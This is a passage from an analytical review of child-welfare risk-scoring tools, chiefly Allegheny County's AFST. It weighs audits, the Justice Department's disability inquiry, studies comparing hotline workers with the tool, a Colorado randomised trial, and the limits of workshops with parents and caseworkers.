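A parent knows her own family's case and a screener sees one result for each report, so neither can see how a scoring rule affects thousands of households. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit research organisation, studied this using Allegheny's records from 2010 to 2014, three months of scores from 2021 and the model's weights for each variable. They focused on a slightly updated Version 2, which was in use when they received the data in July 2021.

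The study's most important finding concerns the rule that gives each household the highest score of any child in it. When each child was scored separately, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell at most points on the scale. Under the household rule, with the county's age conditions, 33 per cent of Black households would have been "high risk", compared with 20 per cent of others. The study counted a household as Black if the records listed any member as Black, which could have made larger families more likely to be counted as Black. But even among households with the same number of children, Black households had higher average scores.

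The developers generally reported accuracy for individual children, even though screeners receive one result per household. The ACLU measured the AFST in ways closer to how the county used it and sometimes found lower accuracy and more frequent false positives, which a screener could miss even after years of using the tool.

The audit also examined a complaint from parents that a family's past follows it forever. The AFST's "ever in" variables record, for example, whether someone has ever been in the county jail, no matter how long ago and whether or not they were convicted. The jail variable applied to 65 per cent of reports on Black households and 40 per cent of others. When the researchers retrained the model without any "ever in" variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. These variables therefore added almost nothing to the tool's overall ranking accuracy and are hard to justify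 on that ground.

Parents were right that their past counted against them in the tool, but removing those variables would have left most of the racial disparity in place. For reports that listed at least five people, removal reduced the racial gap in recommended investigations from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Workshops could not have established that removing the variables would reduce both the gap and the tool's accuracy only slightly.

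Audits are also better at finding software faults. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions made while a glitch caused the first version of the AFST to show incorrect scores. Someone with the inputs and the weights can recalculate a score and find the error. Screeners sometimes noticed that a score seemed strange but could only guess why.

The ACLU results have limits. The organisation campaigns on these issues, the county did not respond to its requests for comment, and Version 3 had replaced the version the ACLU mainly studied by the time it published in 2023. The ACLU had to measure accuracy against placement, and it acknowledges the feedback loop this creates. The finding about household scores is stronger than the accuracy figures because it doesn't depend on placement being a good measure of harm.

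### The inquiry into disabled parents

The same audit compared children whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health history. That history added between zero and three points to a child's score, and three points would take a child from 15 to the mandatory threshold of 18. Removing all the behavioural health data and retraining the model changed its AUC by less than 0.01, so a change that hardly affects average accuracy can still make a considerable difference to one family.

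These variables became a legal issue. In January 2023, Ho and Burke reported in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining the AFST after several people filed complaints the previous autumn. Frank, who had filed one of the complaints for the Hackneys, later told the ABA Journal that the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

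The Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people. Robyn Powell, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the law covers screening tools and eligibility criteria that single out disabled people. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computerized, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. The county told Ho and Burke that disability data help predict removal, and that disabled parents may need extra support. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare, told the Associated Press that there was no evidence that disabled people harm their children at higher rates.

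The county and LaLiberte could both be right, because disability can predict removal when agencies treat disabled parents differently. The model in the invented example passed its audit for the same reason. In a separate case, the Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency had delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and ADHD because of stereotypes and speculation, not anything specific she had done. If caseworkers decide on removals in the same way, a model trained on those removals will score disability as a risk. This objection stands even if the disability data are predictive, as the county argues. Judging by the retrained model, the county could also have achieved similar accuracy without those data. But other variables may stand in for disability, so deleting the obvious disability variables might not protect disabled parents.

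The Justice Department does not appear to have published a finding on Allegheny County's tool as of early December 2026. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) said only that the tool had reportedly come under legal scrutiny. *Reshaped civil rights mission at Justice Department transforms its work, workforce* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the head of the department's Civil Rights Division has pushed out hundreds of longtime lawyers and used the division's powers to pursue the president's agenda. These changes make a finding against the county less likely, but the lack of one doesn't clear the tool.

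### Who can detect each harm

Agencies could make many of these harms measurable by collecting different data. People outside the agency would have to collect some of it, because parents are unlikely to tell an agency that can remove their children how much they fear it.

| Harm | Who can detect it | What an audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model treats past scrutiny of a family as risk | Families and caseworkers may suspect it; auditors can test it with a second measure | Evidence of harm from outside the agency, such as hospital records or independent case reviews |
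| The hotline closes a report about a child in danger | Relatives, teachers, or a screener who sees a later report | Follow-up of closed reports, including later injuries |
| A family goes through a needless investigation | The family, and often the investigator | Independent reviews of cases, and a trial that randomises access to scores |
| Parents avoid services | Parents, advocates and service providers | Anonymous surveys, and service use in similar places with and without a tool |
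| Parents or children suffer fear or stigma | The people concerned | Confidential interviews or surveys, linked to whether a score influenced the case |
| Screeners agree with scores they think are wrong | Screeners, supervisors and researchers who observe them | Recommendations from before and after the score appears, with confidential reasons |
| A scoring rule raises one group's scores | Auditors | Individual and household scores, group membership and the scoring rules |
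| Disability raises a family's score or worsens its treatment | Auditors for the score; parents for the treatment | Disability status, scores recalculated without related variables, and reviews of decisions |
| A software fault produces wrong scores | Auditors, sometimes after a worker notices something odd | The inputs, model version and displayed score for every use |

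## Do the records bear out what families and caseworkers say?

Researchers have used hotline decisions, hospital admissions and case notes to check some of what parents and screeners said, though official records leave out most of the fear and stigma that parents described. Parents and screeners said that the score is harder on Black families, that it leads agencies to investigate more, and that it is wrong in ways a worker can see. The records give good support to the claim that the score is harder on Black families than workers are, but they don't support the fear that racial gaps would grow once workers had the score.

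### What the AFST would have decided alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the Allegheny hotline's decisions with those the AFST would have made alone. The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 hotline workers, so they could ask the workers about the results.

The county has always left the final decision to people, so the researchers had to simulate an automatic hotline. They took reports from August 2016 to May 2018, leaving out any that the hotline screens in or out automatically, and simulated investigating those that scored 15 or higher and closing the rest. The tool's display labelled scores of 15 or higher "high risk", and several workers treated the label as a recommendation to investigate. A threshold of 15 would also have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered.

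The simulation counted each child on each report separately. It used corrected scores because a software fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores until December 2017.

The rule would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the score but didn't have to follow it, produced a gap of 9 points.

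In April 2022, shortly before the paper came out, county staff told the researchers that the county's analysts used different data. The variable that identified each child contained errors, and there was a better marker for families with open cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated every calculation with the data the county recommended, which reduced the number of records from after the tool's introduction from 51,750 to 35,697.

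| Who decides | Data | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST alone | Original | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| AFST alone | Corrected | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the AFST | Original | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Workers with the AFST | Corrected | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the AFST | Original | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers before the AFST | Corrected | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

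The main result held up, since the AFST alone still had a gap more than twice as large as the workers'. But the argument for a threshold of 15 became weaker. In the corrected data, the rule would have led to investigations of about 59 per cent of Black and White children combined, while workers investigated about 47 per cent, so the comparison partly reflects different investigation rates. A much stricter rule would also have had a larger gap than the workers did, however. Investigating only the children with a "mandatory screen-in" label would have covered about 27 per cent of the combined group, with a gap of 11.7 points.

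### How disagreement shrinks a gap

Workers could have narrowed the racial gap without spotting the tool's bias, by overriding the tool at the same rates for Black and White families. In an invented example, a hotline gets 100 reports about Black families and 100 about White families. For both groups, its workers close 30 per cent of the reports that the model would investigate and investigate 40 per cent of those it would close.

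| Invented example | Black families | White families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 100 | |
| Model alone would investigate | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Workers close some of these | −21 | −15 | |
| Workers investigate some of the others | +12 | +20 | |
| Workers investigate in total | 61 | 55 | 6 |

These workers cut the gap from 20 points to 6 without adjusting their decisions for race. Black families are more likely to have high scores, so workers who often disagree with the score will shrink the gap whatever their reasons. Deciding each report by coin toss would eliminate the gap. A smaller gap is therefore not evidence that the workers were right to disagree.

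Allegheny's workers behaved much like the ones in the example. In the original data, of the reports that the rule would have sent for investigation, workers closed about 31 per cent for Black children and 35 per cent for White children. Of the reports that the rule would have closed, they investigated about 45 per cent for Black children and 40 per cent for White children. (These shares are calculated from the paper's totals, because one of its printed percentages for White children doesn't match them.) So when the rule would have led to the same decision, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child.

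The workers' own account fits this. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of past contact with public services and too low if they had little. Most thought they had reduced the racial gap only as a side effect of looking at each case as a whole, and one supervisor called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome". But the interviews took place in 2021, and the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, when the hotline used an earlier version of the tool. The researchers had also shown workers the results before asking for an explanation, which makes it easier to come up with one that fits.

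The records therefore support the claim that the score is harder on Black families than workers are, but they don't show that the higher scores were unfair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap would be justified if the Black children in these reports were in more danger, and placement is too poor a proxy for abuse to show whether they were.

### What changed when workers got the score

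A county deciding whether to adopt a tool needs a different comparison, between its workers with the score and its workers without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues made that comparison in a paper accepted in May 2026. The two authors who helped build the AFST disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company.

They used 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. A report counted as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as White if it listed a White child and no Black children. They then calculated how much more one group's screen-in rate had changed than the other's:

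Change in the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (White rate after − White rate before)

In the raw figures, the Black rate fell by about 4.0 points and the White rate by about 0.7, narrowing the original 11-point gap by 3.3 points. Adjusting for the allegation, type of reporter, children's ages, family size and risk score changed the reduction only slightly, to 3.1 points.

This design assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The assumption would fail if, for example, the county had started another effort against racial bias at about the same time. One reason for the adjustments is that Pennsylvania had widened its definition of child abuse and its list of mandated reporters shortly before.

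For removals, the researchers used reports in the abuse category as a comparison. The county has to investigate all of these reports, so the score can't affect which of those families it visits. Any general change in how the county treated Black and White families should show up in these reports too. Relative to them, the racial gap in removals within three months of a discretionary report narrowed by 1.7 points, which is about half its earlier size. The margin of error just includes zero, so the gap may not have changed.

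Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the gap varied less between screeners once the tool was in use. They could compare only 29 screeners, but the result supports the worker who told interviewers that decisions had become more consistent.

### How both results can be true

The two papers make different comparisons, so their findings can both be true. Cheng and colleagues compare the model alone with workers who have the score, and find a larger gap between Black and White families for the model alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare workers before and after they had the score, and find that the gap narrowed. In the invented example, suppose the same workers had investigated 60 Black families and 50 White families before they had a score, a gap of 10 points. The first comparison is then between a gap of 20 for the model alone and 6 for workers with the score, and the second is between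 10 for workers without the score and the same 6.

The high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default, is the most likely reason a score that is harder on Black families could help to narrow the gap. Before the tool, workers investigated Black families more often than White families with equally high scores. In the highest band, 18 to 20, that gap narrowed by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent.

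Suppose, in another invented example, that 40 of 100 Black families and 20 of 100 White families score in the top band. Without the tool, workers investigate 80 per cent of these Black families (32) and 70 per cent of these White families (14). A default then raises both rates to 85 per cent, or 34 Black families and 17 White families. The gap in families investigated falls from 18 to 17, but the hotline investigates two more Black families than before.

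So a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that the hotline affects Black families less. Logan Stapleton, who worked on both the 2022 analysis and the parents' workshops, told the Associated Press that the tool is "not decreasing the impact among Black families". It's unclear from the records whether he was right. Black families' overall screen-in rate did fall, but the hotline was already investigating a shrinking share of reports before the tool was introduced. The tool raised screen-in rates in the top band, and Rittenhouse and colleagues think the extra investigations were disproportionately of White families.

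The researchers disagree more directly about what to do with the high-risk protocol. Cheng and colleagues warn against even partial automation of this kind because it could discourage workers from disagreeing when they have good reason to. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the protocol produced much of the improvement. They found that fewer children in the top band entered foster care within six months after the hotline closed a report about them. But investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months became more common in that band. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit probably outweighs this drawback, partly because some of these families may have received help. That is plausible, but the records don't include the harm an investigation does to a family, which parents talked about most.

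### How much did the gap narrow?

Other comparisons of Allegheny before and after the tool show smaller changes. In the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points to 7.1. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 Stanford evaluation, which the county commissioned, the gap fell from 9 points to 7, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers on the 2022 paper. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) says the same evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports that the tool did not significantly change disparities.

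The estimates mostly agree that the gap was 7 to 8 points after the tool arrived, but they differ on the gap before it. Rittenhouse and colleagues start in 2010, while the corrected analysis starts in January 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues also note that the gap was unusually small in the three months before the launch, so comparing only with those months makes the tool seem to have had no effect. Their year-by-year figures show the overall gap falling sharply in 2016 and then growing again, though the improvement in the top band lasted.

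The gap therefore probably narrowed somewhat, though by an uncertain amount. None of these studies found that it widened, which is evidence against the prediction by some parents and workers that a score would make racial disparities worse, but not against their broader complaint about surveillance. According to the Stanford evaluation, the tool stopped the decline in the share of reports that the hotline investigated, so families may have had more investigations than they would have without it.

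The county's 2024 evaluation shows that most reports are discretionary, so even a small change in how the hotline treats them affects many families. Only about a third of investigations led to an open case, which gives some support to parents who complained of needless investigations. Some of the rest may still have been worth doing, because nobody could have known beforehand that the child was safe.

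### When the tool showed the wrong score

Screeners said they could tell when a score was off, and the software fault made it possible to test this. For more than a year, some of the tool's database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history. Most of the displayed scores matched the correct score or came close, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the "mandatory screen-in" label.

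*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, so workers weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is strong evidence against the idea that screeners simply follow the model's score, but weaker evidence for their claim that they can see context the model lacks. The missing information was in the county's Data Warehouse, so a screener could notice a wrong score just by reading the file. Deciding that a high score reflects a custody dispute is a harder judgement, which this comparison doesn't test. The result is also an average, and some screeners may still have accepted a wrong score because managers were counting overrides.

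It is still unclear whether workers are right more often than the tool. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months, and a decision to close a report as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the AFST alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. After the correction, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the AFST and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

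The measure is also a poor test of the AFST alone, because it compares the tool's recommendations with what happened after the workers' decisions, and those decisions may have changed the outcome.

The results for low scores are harder to dismiss, and they weaken workers' claim that low scores often miss danger. In the original data, closing every report with a score of 5 would have been right for 90 per cent of the children, while workers' decisions on those reports were right for 61 per cent. Workers had investigated many low-scoring families, and usually neither a removal nor a quick new report followed. The claim could still be true, because screeners look for problems such as an empty fridge, which a caseworker can fix without removing the child.

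### Injuries in a randomised trial

Most of the evidence from Allegheny relies on what the child protection agency did. Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial tested another tool from the AFST's developers and used hospital records, which give a better idea of whether children were safer.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of the state's largest counties and included 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and later reports on the same family stayed in the same group. Teams could see the scores for one group but not the other. They did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

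Hospital records give encouraging but not conclusive evidence that children were safer when teams could see the score. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, including visits for injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, and the margin of error just excludes zero. Injury admissions were 21 per cent lower, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, but the margin of error just includes zero. Visits for confirmed maltreatment were too rare to give a useful result on their own.

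The Colorado teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. This is evidence against the fear that a score will automatically lead to more investigations. But the teams had no equivalent of Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which raised screen-in rates for the highest-scoring families. The rules attached to a score may give parents more reason to worry about investigations than the score itself.

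The trial also supports what Allegheny's workers said in interviews, that the score is most helpful when they are unsure. The gains were concentrated in the more complex reports, including those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which supports workers' claim that they have knowledge the model lacks. Grimon and Mills had to simulate the algorithm's decisions, as Cheng and colleagues did, because letting it make real decisions was neither legal nor practical.

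The trial is less useful on race. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in that comparison had about 23. Earlier versions of Grimon and Mills's paper also reported a highly significant reduction in gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but this result came from a mistake in how they had used their statistics software. In the corrected version, the gaps are 50 to 80 per cent smaller, but chance could explain the difference.

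Parents said that fear of the agency keeps families from getting help. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in how often children went to hospital overall, so the fall in injuries probably didn't come from parents avoiding doctors. But that finding doesn't test the parents' claim. Families whose reports the teams closed often never learned that anyone had reported them, and a mother who avoided a clinic because she had heard about risk scores would have been just as afraid in either group. A test would have to compare places that have a tool with places that don't, and ask parents what they know about the tool.

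It is also unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. Eiermann points out in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that studies of how such tools affect decisions overwhelmingly cover single jurisdictions, most of them in criminal justice. The difference between Colorado's optional score and Allegheny's default is a good reason to take this limitation seriously.

### Risk scores against case notes

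Caseworkers often said that scores leave out the context they record in their notes. If so, a model that uses the notes might predict better. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested this with records on 277 families at an agency in the American Midwest that helps parents get their children back from care.

The scores came from two common questionnaires, not from a model like the AFST. Parents rate their own attitudes to raising children in one, and caseworkers rate the family's home, relationships and safety in the other. The researchers trained 14 models to predict whether the child would return to a birth parent when the agency finished its work with the family. They trained the models on the scores, on topics that software had found in the notes, or on both.

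The best model that used only scores was right 86.4 per cent of the time. Always predicting a return would have been right about 80 per cent of the time, because about that share of the children went home. The hard part is identifying the children who don't go home, and this model found only 16.7 per cent of them. The best model that used only notes found 35.7 per cent. A coin toss would find half, but it would also be wrong about half of the children who did go home.

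The result supports caseworkers' doubts about these questionnaires. It also supports their claim that notes contain different information, because the notes described relationships and events that the scores missed. But it makes it seem less likely that an agency could fix a risk score by adding the notes, since they didn't predict the outcome well either. The notes also record the caseworker's view of the family, so they may contain the agency's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

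These percentages are rough. Only 145 families had the scores that the best score-based model used, and if about a fifth of their children didn't go home, the 16.7 per cent may be based on just a few cases. The result is also weak evidence about the AFST, which uses different data to predict something different much earlier in a case.

Some scores were missing because a parent had refused the questionnaire, was in jail or hospital, or had moved away. Parents who refuse may be the ones who trust the agency least, and the comparison can't show whether a score would have described them fairly.

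## How far can the findings be trusted?

Workshops and interviews can leave people out, just as agency records can. How much this matters depends on the claim. It takes fairly little evidence to show that a tool could cause a harm, more to show that the harm has happened to someone, and much more to show that it is common.

### Possible, actual and common harms

One fear is that a score will make staff act against their own judgement. Workers in the 2022 workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues expected to be blamed if they overruled a model and a child died. That is a believable reason to defer to the score, so it shows that the harm is possible. Researchers at the Allegheny hotline had stronger evidence because they watched a screener defer to a high score, but they saw too few decisions to say how often this happens.

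Few of the parents Washington interviewed knew about the algorithms, so a parent's account can be good evidence of how a caseworker treated her but weak evidence that a score was the reason for that treatment.

| Evidence | Could the harm happen? | Has it happened to someone? | Is it common? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions to a scenario, comic or briefing | Yes, if people can explain how | No | No |
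| A parent's account of her own case | Yes | Often for the treatment, rarely for the tool's part in it | No |
| Watching staff use a score | Yes | Yes, especially if staff explain their reasons | Only with many observations, and only for that office |
| Agency records | Yes | Yes, for harms the agency records | Yes, for those same harms |
| A survey of randomly chosen families | Yes | Yes, but parents may still not know the tool's part | Yes, if enough families answer |

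Small samples also make silence hard to interpret. If a harm affects a share *p* of families, and researchers choose *n* parents at random, the chance that at least one of them has experienced it is:

Chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The 2022 workshops included 14 parents. In a random sample of 14 parents, a harm that affects one family in 20 has about a 51 per cent chance of being mentioned, and a harm that affects one in 100 has a 13 per cent chance. Even if none of the 14 had experienced a harm, it could plausibly affect almost one family in five. These figures are optimistic because they assume that everyone who has experienced the harm recognises and mentions it.

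### Who came, and who invited them

The parents in those workshops were not a random sample, and almost all of them probably came from a single organisation. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people through one contact at an organisation for affected parents. They recruited another 23 by snowball sampling, in which contacts pass an invitation on to people they know, starting with the team's own contacts in child-protection agencies and schools of social work. The analysis excludes one of these 36 people, who attended only part of a workshop.

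A parent whom the agency has helped has little reason to join such an organisation, so the workshops may overstate how many parents reject risk models. But parents who are very afraid of the agency may also avoid research, which would make the workshops understate that number. The workers were probably unusual too. Stapleton and colleagues were surprised by how strongly the workers criticised their own agencies, and suggest that critical workers may have been more likely to volunteer.

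This matters much less for the claim that a harm is possible. A finding is also more credible when people with different interests report it. Parents and Allegheny's hotline staff both said that a score counts a family's past contact with public services against it, and the ACLU's analysis of the tool's variables supports them. That agreement adds more than hearing from another dozen parents from the same organisation would.

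### Wording, group pressure and the choice of themes

The invitation to the 2022 workshops was for people to share their "concerns with the use and design of predictive technologies". The discussion was more balanced, since the organisers asked for pros and cons. But the briefing resembled the paper's background section, which calls the outcomes models predict "often vague and rarely observable" and gives no figures on accuracy or on what happens to children. The briefing might help explain why responses appeared to shift towards disagreement from the first survey to the second.

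The 2018 workshops, which involved an agency, were biased in a different way. Toi Āria's *The Comfort Board* describes a method connected with that project. A facilitator reads out a scenario, and participants stand on a large floor board to show how comfortable they are with it. One axis is benefit and the other is trust, though the designers say one might expect risk instead. A mother can use the board to show that she distrusts the agency, but it has no separate axis for how much danger she thinks her family is in.

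Participants can also see where everyone else is standing, so anyone who disagrees has to stand apart from the group. Some people will. In an early trial in New Zealand, a Māori participant objected to instructions that asked only for his individual view: "I don't see myself or my community in this." Toi Āria changed the script so that people could also answer for their family or community. If he had kept quiet, the designers might never have noticed the problem.

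Stapleton and colleagues held two workshops for parents only, which leaders of the parents' organisation helped to run. Parents didn't have to speak in front of caseworkers, but anyone who liked the models had to say so in front of those leaders. In another workshop, all four participants worked in child protection, and by the end they agreed that abolishing the system would be best. They may have arrived with that opinion or talked each other into it, and the surveys can't show which because they didn't ask about abolition. The surveys did give anyone who liked the models a more private way to say so.

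The researchers then published the themes they thought most relevant to readers at a computing conference on fairness, and left out some that concerned child welfare but not the models or future design. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the discussion was about models and how much was about, say, court hearings. But the paper lists which participants made each point, so readers can check how many people raised it. Ten people opposed using demographic data or zip codes, for example, while only two proposed the tool to advise mandated reporters. These counts leave out people who agreed without speaking.

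### What sponsorship can explain

The 2018 and 2022 workshops are not completely separate, so they do not offer a clean comparison between research done with an agency and research done without one. Three of the five people who wrote up the 2018 workshops also co-wrote the paper by Chouldechova and colleagues on developing the AFST, and one of those three worked on the 2022 study too. None of the known funding for either project came from a child-protection agency. CSDA reports that a computing society's data-mining group provided seed money for the first. The US National Science Foundation, partly through a programme with Amazon, and a Carnegie Mellon research centre paid for the second.

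Working with an agency probably narrowed the questions researchers asked. Stapleton and colleagues suggest that researchers with agency partners may have had fewer choices to offer participants, because the agencies had already decided to use algorithms or had been ordered to. Chouldechova later presented the 2018 project alongside a warning that algorithms need "a licence to operate from the public". If researchers start by asking how an agency can earn trust, it isn't surprising that they recommend transparency and better communication. But academics without an agency partner might well have chosen the same question.

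The comparison doesn't show that the developers hid criticism or that participants held back because of them. Brown and colleagues reported general distrust, which was unlikely to help promote a risk tool. That finding deserves some extra weight because it went against the researchers' interests.

Independent researchers have commitments too. Stapleton and colleagues deliberately sided with affected families and urge other researchers to become "academic accomplices". Their advice to drop the models therefore needs as much scrutiny as the developers' advice to explain them better. Participants may also doubt that a study is independent, even when told that it is. One attorney suspected that the inventors of the models were running the 2022 workshops to prepare answers to critics.

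Researchers could measure the effect of sponsorship by randomly assigning similar participants to workshops run by an agency or by outsiders, and to narrow or open questions within each type of workshop. Without a comparison like this, nobody can isolate the sponsor's influence.

Sponsorship is also an issue for trials. Grimon and Mills thank the tool's developers for "indispensable support and feedback", although their funding came from Princeton. Sponsors have less room to influence random assignment and hospital records than a researcher's choice of themes.

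### The children who weren't there

Supporters of risk tools object that researchers who hold workshops with parents hear a lot about needless investigations and very little about investigations that should have happened. This objection is more serious than the one about biased recruitment. A child who is badly hurt after a hotline closes a report will not be at a workshop about the hotline. Babies can't describe neglect, and parents who have hurt a child are unlikely to volunteer it. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026), a think-tank paper in favour of the tools, has a chapter called "The Concerns Are Real and So Is the Cost of Doing Nothing".

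There is evidence that hotlines miss such children. Chouldechova and colleagues report that reviews of critical incidents, the gravest cases, found many in which staff had closed one call after another. Each decision was defensible on its own, but the full history showed that the agency should have intervened. They also report that 53 per cent of children whose reports the hotline closed before the AFST was introduced were the subject of a new allegation within two years. This figure is weaker evidence, because the county concluded that the risk of another report was a poor guide to whether a family needed investigating.

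Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, gave a similar reason for a newer tool in Los Angeles County. In CELCIS's webinar *Can AI improve decision-making and outcomes when it comes to children's care*, she recalled that the county's head of child welfare called her after a child had died because he was tired of discovering missed information only after a death. The tool now alerts supervisors to the most complex investigations. She said that deaths and near-deaths fell by more than 20 per cent in the three pilot offices, compared with similar high-risk cases in the other 16. That would be a very important benefit, but she didn't say how the county chose the pilot offices, and deaths and near-deaths are rare enough that chance could have affected the result. The alerts also concern families already under investigation, so the result doesn't show that a score would protect children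 whose reports a hotline closes.

Former foster youth can describe some of what parents leave out. In *Torn Apart*, Flores describes reporting her own abuse at 12 and says, "I am alive only because this country has a system of protection". She accuses academics who want to abolish that system of ignoring people like her. Flores published the essay on a blog whose owner, Marie Cohen, argues that foundations, agencies and journalists pick the former foster youth who support their views, and that large surveys give a more positive picture of foster care. Neither was writing about risk models. The one former foster youth in the 2022 workshops was very critical of the models, so not everyone who has been in care would defend them.

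Recruiting more former foster youth would be a good but partial reply to the objection. The objection is mainly about children whose reports were all closed. Those children never entered foster care, so even a perfect sample of former foster youth would leave them out. Researchers would also need to find adults who suffered abuse that no agency acted on.

Children can also take part, although the 2022 study excluded anyone under 18. *We can connect* (Larkins, 2023) describes work with care-experienced children on digital tools for social care, including ways to hold the system to account. The National Children's Bureau set up separate groups of disabled children and adolescents, young care leavers, and parents for a UK study of care assessments. *Analysis of focus group responses from care experienced young people* (Connor and Lynch, 2018) reports on discussions in England that ran alongside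 a survey. Using both is a sensible way to check whether a small group's opinions are widespread.

None of these projects tested a risk score, but a method from northern England could be adapted to trace the entries that feed one. Children's Information Project's *Care leavers in North Yorkshire* describes a workshop where three young people discussed the data held on them while making Christmas wreaths. The researcher also shadowed five care leavers at meetings with their advisers and, with their permission, read their online records. This let her trace how a conversation became an entry in a file and eventually a national statistic.

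Evidence about babies has to come from what happens to them. The Colorado trial used hospital records for both children whom teams investigated and children whose reports they closed. The apparent fall in injuries is uncertain, but parents in a workshop could not have discovered it. Baron and colleagues studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County and found that access to a score increased placements of the highest-risk children and reduced later maltreatment referrals. Flores might see the extra placements as protection, while many parents in the workshops would see them as harm, and the totals can't show who is right about a particular child.

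Critics also reply that a baby whom an agency removes for no good reason can't speak for herself either, and that her parents may be the only people who will speak for her. They add that the objection depends on the assumption that a tool would find the children a hotline misses. At the same webinar, the computer scientist Shion Guha argued that models often learn how agencies intervene rather than the underlying harm. Chouldechova and colleagues warned that the first AFST could easily miss an acute incident described in a call, because it didn't use the allegation.

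The objection still seriously weakens the conclusion that risk models do more harm than good, because workshops with parents can't measure how many children a tool protects. But it gives no reason to doubt a mother's account of what an investigation did to her family.

### The missing measure of detection

It would be useful to know how much of the harm participation finds:

Detection rate = harms that participants identify ÷ all harms the tool causes

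Nobody can calculate this, because nobody has a complete list of the harms. People would also have to agree on whether to count a thousand frightened parents as one kind of harm or as a thousand cases, and whether to count a placement as a harm or a rescue.

Two panels working separately could give a rough estimate. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times, and the same calculation works for a list of harms:

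Estimated total = (harms found by panel A × harms found by panel B) ÷ harms found by both

Suppose panel A finds 20 harms, panel B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The panels have found 25 different harms between them, so about five are still missing. This calculation assumes that the panels work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. Two panels from the same parents' organisation would probably produce similar lists, which would make the estimate too low if both had overlooked children in closed reports. Panels with completely different concerns would have few harms in common, which would make the estimate too high.

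Another test would be to build a demonstration tool with invented families and deliberate errors, such as a family history that wrongly shows up as empty. Some groups would get a version without the errors, so that researchers could count false alarms as well as discoveries. This would give a true detection rate, but only for faults that somebody had thought of, and it wouldn't cover fear or stigma. The AFST's real software fault came close to such a test for hotline staff, but families never had a chance to spot it.

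Finding harms that take time to appear would require follow-up. Before a launch, auditors and separate panels of parents, caseworkers and former foster youth could write down the harms they expect. Researchers would then follow families for several years in places with and without the tool, including families whose reports the hotline had closed. They could use hospital records, confidential interviews and independent case reviews. Harms that nobody predicted would lower the detection rate, and predictions that didn't come true would count as false alarms.

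Someone would still have to decide which outcomes were harms. Field Center's *When Advocacy Silences* reports Flores's proposal that young people help design research questions, interpret the findings and decide how to use them. In a follow-up study, young people and the parents could classify the same placements without seeing the other group's answers, and the researchers could publish a detection rate based on each group's answers.

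## What makes it hard for families and caseworkers to take part?

Separate panels of parents and caseworkers would help show how many harms a participatory evaluation misses, but recruiting them is difficult. Families often don't know that a tool exists, and the agency using it controls access to staff, records and the model. Parents who come forward may worry about losing a child, and caseworkers may worry about losing their jobs. Researchers have found ways around most of these problems, but they usually have to give up some evidence to do so.

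### Finding people who don't know they have a score

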